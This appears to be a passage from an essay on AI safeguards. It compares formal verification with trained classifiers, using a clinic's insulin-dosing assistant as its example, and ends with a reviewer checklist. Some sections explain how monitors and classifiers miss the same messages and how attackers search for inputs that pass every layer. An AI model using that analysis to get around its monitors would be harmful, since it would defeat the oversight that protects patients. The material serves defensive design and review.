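With ε = 0.001, the bound is 99% for 10 steps but only 37% for 1,000. One proposal is to authorise a system for a limited time and shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. The proposal also includes a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands control to a backup when the two diverge.

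One critic, commenting under Ammann's reply, calls the whole agenda "vaporware" and says that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The objection to monitoring is mistaken, because the guarantee depends on the model being right, and the monitor tests whether it is. The "vaporware" charge is stronger. Advocates fairly answer that the proposals are recent and that funded projects will test them, but they have not yet demonstrated that the agenda works.

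Researchers also disagree about whether a system can learn a trustworthy world model from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that it can, citing methods that measure how far a learned model departs from the environment it summarises. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) warns that accurate predictions do not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to an unsafe decision. In the clinic, a glucose model that is right on average could be badly wrong for a patient with an infection.

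### Specifications, and where the dispute stands

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a rule such as "never give harmful advice" would need a very detailed world model, because harm depends on the reader's circumstances. The alternative is to forbid advice that the system "believes" is harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read a large model's beliefs. A simpler measure that usually tracks harm may stop doing so once a capable system optimises against that measure.

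Even software can be hard to specify once it affects other systems. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of a program that sends innocent-looking requests to an internet database server and happens to trigger an unknown bug. A proof that the program harms nothing would have to cover every system it might contact. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* argues that such limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental and that better tools will not remove them.

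Omohundro argues that engineers should design systems so that they can be verified. For machines that make DNA, he proposes having a biosafety board choose a list of permitted sequences and proving that the machine makes nothing else. This is much more feasible than the 2023 paper's suggestion that design software should release only molecules that are provably safe for humans, but the list also blocks acceptable requests that are not on it.

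Dickson also points out that even with a correct proof, a buyer cannot easily tell whether the physical machine or remote chatbot they are using is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, but accepts that they work only if nobody has tampered with the hardware.

The two sides now agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Ammann writes that natural language is too open for this approach, which makes it unpromising for chatbots. She recommends it for areas that science understands well, such as electrical grids. She directs a British government research programme on the subject. *Safeguarded AI*, her report, says that in 2026 the programme moved £18 million from training AI models to building verification tools and made cybersecurity its first application. The programme also concluded that international agreement on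 gatekeepers had become less likely. The report adds that as AI takes over finding proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to review.

What remains in dispute is how many of the dangerous uses of AI fall in areas where anyone can write those specifications.

### Where meaning and attackers favour classifiers

A classifier can learn from examples that nobody knows how to turn into a rule. The clinic's nurses can label 5,000 messages as acceptable or dangerous without agreeing on a definition of discouragement. In biology, dangerous work is often just as hard to define. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Its developers first had to isolate the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, so a rule against extracting such toxins would have stopped them.

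A company can also start with a classifier that draws a crude boundary and improve it later, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards. Anthropic estimates that waiting for the better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. A half-finished proof can't be used in the meantime, although a proof of a narrower property might be.

When attackers invent a new disguise, developers can retrain the classifier on examples of it, and the new version may also recognise variants missing from those examples. But the classifier usually improves only after an attack has succeeded, which is too late if a single success would be catastrophic.

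The two approaches can also work together inside a single rule. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0 to level 7 by how much safety they would provide. At level 2, an AI system interprets instructions written in ordinary language, which is close to what a classifier trained from a constitution does. At level 4, the specification is a logical rule in which a neural network defines some of the terms. The clinic could write such a rule: "If a message discourages urgent care, do not send it." Software can enforce the rule exactly, while a classifier decides what counts as discouraging. The rule then blocks every message the classifier flags, but not those it misses.

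### What safety rules ask of learned components

Industrial safety standards often limit how frequently a protective function may fail. For functions in frequent use, the least demanding of the four levels in IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours and requires a disciplined development process. At 1,000 messages a day, the clinic's assistant drafts 10 bad ones. A classifier that misses 5% of these lets one through every 48 hours, which is about 2,000 times the limit if each counts as a dangerous failure. Software that compares three numbers is simple enough for engineers to aim at these levels.

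Guidance on AI itself is less settled. *Science of Safe AI* lists several efforts, including UL 4600, under which makers of autonomous vehicles present a structured argument that their product is safe, and ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that describes methods but does not impose requirements. One arrangement the ISO report covers is a conventional safety function that protects equipment under AI control, which is the role of the clinic's dose check.

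Aviation regulators are writing more specific rules. In 2025, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal prepares for two levels of use, AI that assists people and AI that works jointly with them. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to fit this framework into the rules for each part of aviation. Its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* covers the same two levels. Under EASA's approach, developers must define the operating conditions for which they designed the learned component, much as the clinic defines the precondition P.

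Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that its framework limits, for now, how critical a function AI may perform, and that it prevents "adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related AI systems". A classifier that updates itself on each day's attacks would conflict with that rule. Developers could still retrain a classifier offline and release it as a new version, but they would probably have to repeat the assurance work each time. Fast retraining, one of the classifier's main advantages, is therefore less useful in an aircraft than in a chatbot.

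The AI Act also requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to bring it to a halt "in a safe state". It names backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to make a system robust, but neither provision defines the safe state.

### What happens after a block

A chatbot can usually stay safe by not answering. A user who gets no answer to a chemistry question is annoyed and can look elsewhere, but a person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin can become dangerously ill within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars, because nobody can simply switch off the controller while the car is on the road. They ask for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state, as in the Simplex architecture.

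The quality of the fallback determines how readily a system should block. The earlier rule for a single exchange assumed that blocking a bad output does no harm. If the fallback does harm F either way, and a bad output that gets through does harm C, the system should block an output with probability p of being bad when

p > F/C

Let C be 1,000. If the fallback is a refusal with F = 1, the system should block any output with more than a 0.1% chance of being bad. If the fallback is giving no insulin, with F = 300, it should block only outputs with more than a 30% chance. If a nurse calls back within ten minutes, F falls to 10 and the threshold drops to 1%. With the same classifier, the clinic can block far more doubtful outputs when the fallback is better.

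Anthropic could use a wide safety margin for Fable 5 partly because a weaker model answered the blocked requests. Most of the harm fell on users in biology, for whom the weaker model was a poor substitute.

A fallback also has to keep up with the number of blocked messages. If a nurse needs two minutes per message, the roughly 19 messages that the clinic's classifier blocks each day take about 40 minutes. The approved-sentence rule blocks 300 a day, which would take ten hours, so in practice those patients would get the leaflet. Someone who floods the assistant with suspicious messages can also keep the nurse too busy to answer genuine ones.

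For the doses, the clinic needs different fallbacks for different faults. If the layer's result breaks a limit slightly, software can scale the doses down. If the network fails or the patient's record is out of date, the system can check a plan that her doctor approved in advance against today's allowance, then offer it. If the allowance is negative, no order is possible, and the system has to contact the doctor immediately, because a patient who needs no insulin now may need some overnight. The fallback should not depend on the equipment that failed. An internet outage that stops the classifier may also cut off messages to the nurse, so every patient needs the clinic's telephone number on paper.

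### Why two classifiers help less than they seem to

Dalrymple and colleagues mention adding a second classifier to detect malicious inputs. How much this reduces misses depends on how often both classifiers miss the same messages. If two classifiers each miss 5% of bad messages and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 0.25%. If the second misses half of what the first misses, together they miss 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5%, ten times as many.

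Misses overlap even when the classifiers are unrelated, because some messages are harder to classify than others. Suppose 90% of bad messages are obvious and each classifier misses 1% of them, while the other 10% are subtle and each classifier misses 41% of those. Each classifier then misses 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 5% of bad messages overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, two classifiers jointly miss 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 1.7% of bad messages, about seven times the 0.25% that full independence would give. A third classifier of the same kind would lower the rate to 0.7%, whereas full independence would give 0.0125%. Nearly all of the remaining misses are subtle messages.

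Safeguards are more likely to miss the same messages when they share training data or blind spots. If a patient mentions her chest pain only on the telephone, every classifier that reads only the chat will miss it. Attackers also search for messages that pass the whole system, so the overlap in misses can be much larger under attack than on ordinary test messages.

False blocks also add up. If either classifier can block a message and each wrongly blocks 1% of acceptable messages, together they wrongly block up to 2% of them. If the system blocks only when both agree, it wrongly blocks at most 1%, but misses rise to 7.5% in the example with a 2.5% overlap (5% + 5% − 2.5%). Before buying a second classifier, the clinic should check whether lowering the first one's threshold would prevent as many misses with the same number of false blocks.

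Measuring the overlap takes more data than measuring either miss rate. Out of 1,000 known bad messages, the first classifier misses about 50, and only those 50 can be used to estimate the overlap. If the second classifier misses 25 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the overlap is about 36% to 64%, which corresponds to a joint miss rate between 1.8% and 3.2%.

A second safeguard helps most when it uses different information from the first. Anthropic's probe reads the guarded model's activations and made different mistakes from the company's text classifier. A nurse can call the patient and learn what the chat left out. The rule that every message must open with emergency instructions when glucose is low does not depend on judging the text, so it still protects the patient when every classifier fails.

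### The complete dosing assistant

The whole system can now be assembled from these parts, with each requirement sorted as before into exact rules, stand-ins and judgements.

| Part | Safeguard | What holds | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's record | Checks on age, allowance and prescription | The record passes these checks | Call the doctor |
| Two doses | Constraint layer, rounding down, final check | Doses are non-negative and within the recorded allowance | Plan approved in advance, if it passes the same check |
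| Order | Grammar, then an ordinary parser | The order is valid and contains the checked doses | Write the order with a fixed template |
| Advice | Fixed opening, classifier, nurse | The opening appears when required; the rest is a measured miss rate | Leaflet, then a nurse's call |

The system first checks the record. It compares the daily limit with the doctor's original prescription, rejects a glucose reading that is too old, and makes sure the allowance is not negative. If the two limits differ, it calls the doctor instead of choosing one.

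The network then outputs two doses, and a constraint layer moves them to the nearest point inside the triangle. The developers train the network with this layer in place. The software rounds the doses down to whole units and checks them against the limits. It also logs the size of each correction and sends the order to the doctor if the correction exceeds, for example, 3 units.

A language model should not choose the doses again when it writes the order. The software can build a grammar that accepts only an order containing exactly the checked doses or a referral to the doctor. If the developers don't need the model's judgement here, a template that inserts the two numbers is simpler and avoids distortion. In either case, a parser reads the finished order and compares its doses with the checked ones before the dispenser acts.

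The advice needs the most attention because it can undo the protection on the doses. If the order is for 5 units but the message gives the dose as 8, the patient can inject the other 3 from a pen at home. The system should therefore insert the doses into the message itself and block the model from writing digits. This rule is easy to enforce token by token, but the model could still write "eight" or "double tonight's dose". The classifier has to catch those phrases, so its training examples should include advice that contradicts the order.

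The classifier reads the patient's question, her record, the order and the complete draft, and the system holds the draft until the classifier has finished. If the score exceeds the threshold, the patient gets the leaflet at once and a nurse reviews the exchange. The nurse should judge the draft before seeing the score, since people tend to defer to automated scores.

If the nurse reviewed only blocked messages, she would never find a miss. Of the 980 or so messages that pass each day, about one in 2,000 is bad. If she also checked 20 of them at random each day, she would find a bad one about every 100 days. Checking the 20 with the highest scores below the threshold should find misses sooner and supply better training examples, but only the random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the miss rate. The clinic could split the 20 daily checks between the two methods.

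### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer of such a system can use the following questions. Several are based on a report in which GovAI notes that current evaluations focus on safeguards around the model and neglect access controls and monitoring after release.

1. Ask for each required property in writing, with its precondition. Then try to find an output that passes the test and still injures someone.
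2. For every claimed guarantee, ask what single observation would refute it. If the answer is "a higher failure rate than promised", ask for the rate, the sample size and where the sample came from.
3. List the assumptions about the world, such as a complete injection record. Find out who checks each one and how often.
4. Feed the constraint layer an impossible case, such as an allowance of −3 units, and a wrong but plausible limit. The first should trigger the fallback, and a comparison with a second source should catch the other.
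5. Check the final output after rounding, formatting and transmission.
6. Ask for misses and false blocks at the same threshold, broken down by language, topic and type of patient.
7. If the developers multiply the miss rates of two safeguards, ask how many of the first one's misses they gave to the second.
8. Trigger every fallback on purpose, at the busiest hour and with the network down. Measure how long a patient waits for a dose or a call.
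9. Compare the outputs with one another. A message that contradicts the order should not leave the system.
10. Confirm that each safeguard runs on every route to the model, including test platforms and staff accounts, and that its logs reach a person.
11. Ask which tests the developers repeat after a change to the network, the rules, the threshold or the software, and look at the results from the last change.
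12. Find out who can switch a safeguard off, and whether anyone would notice.
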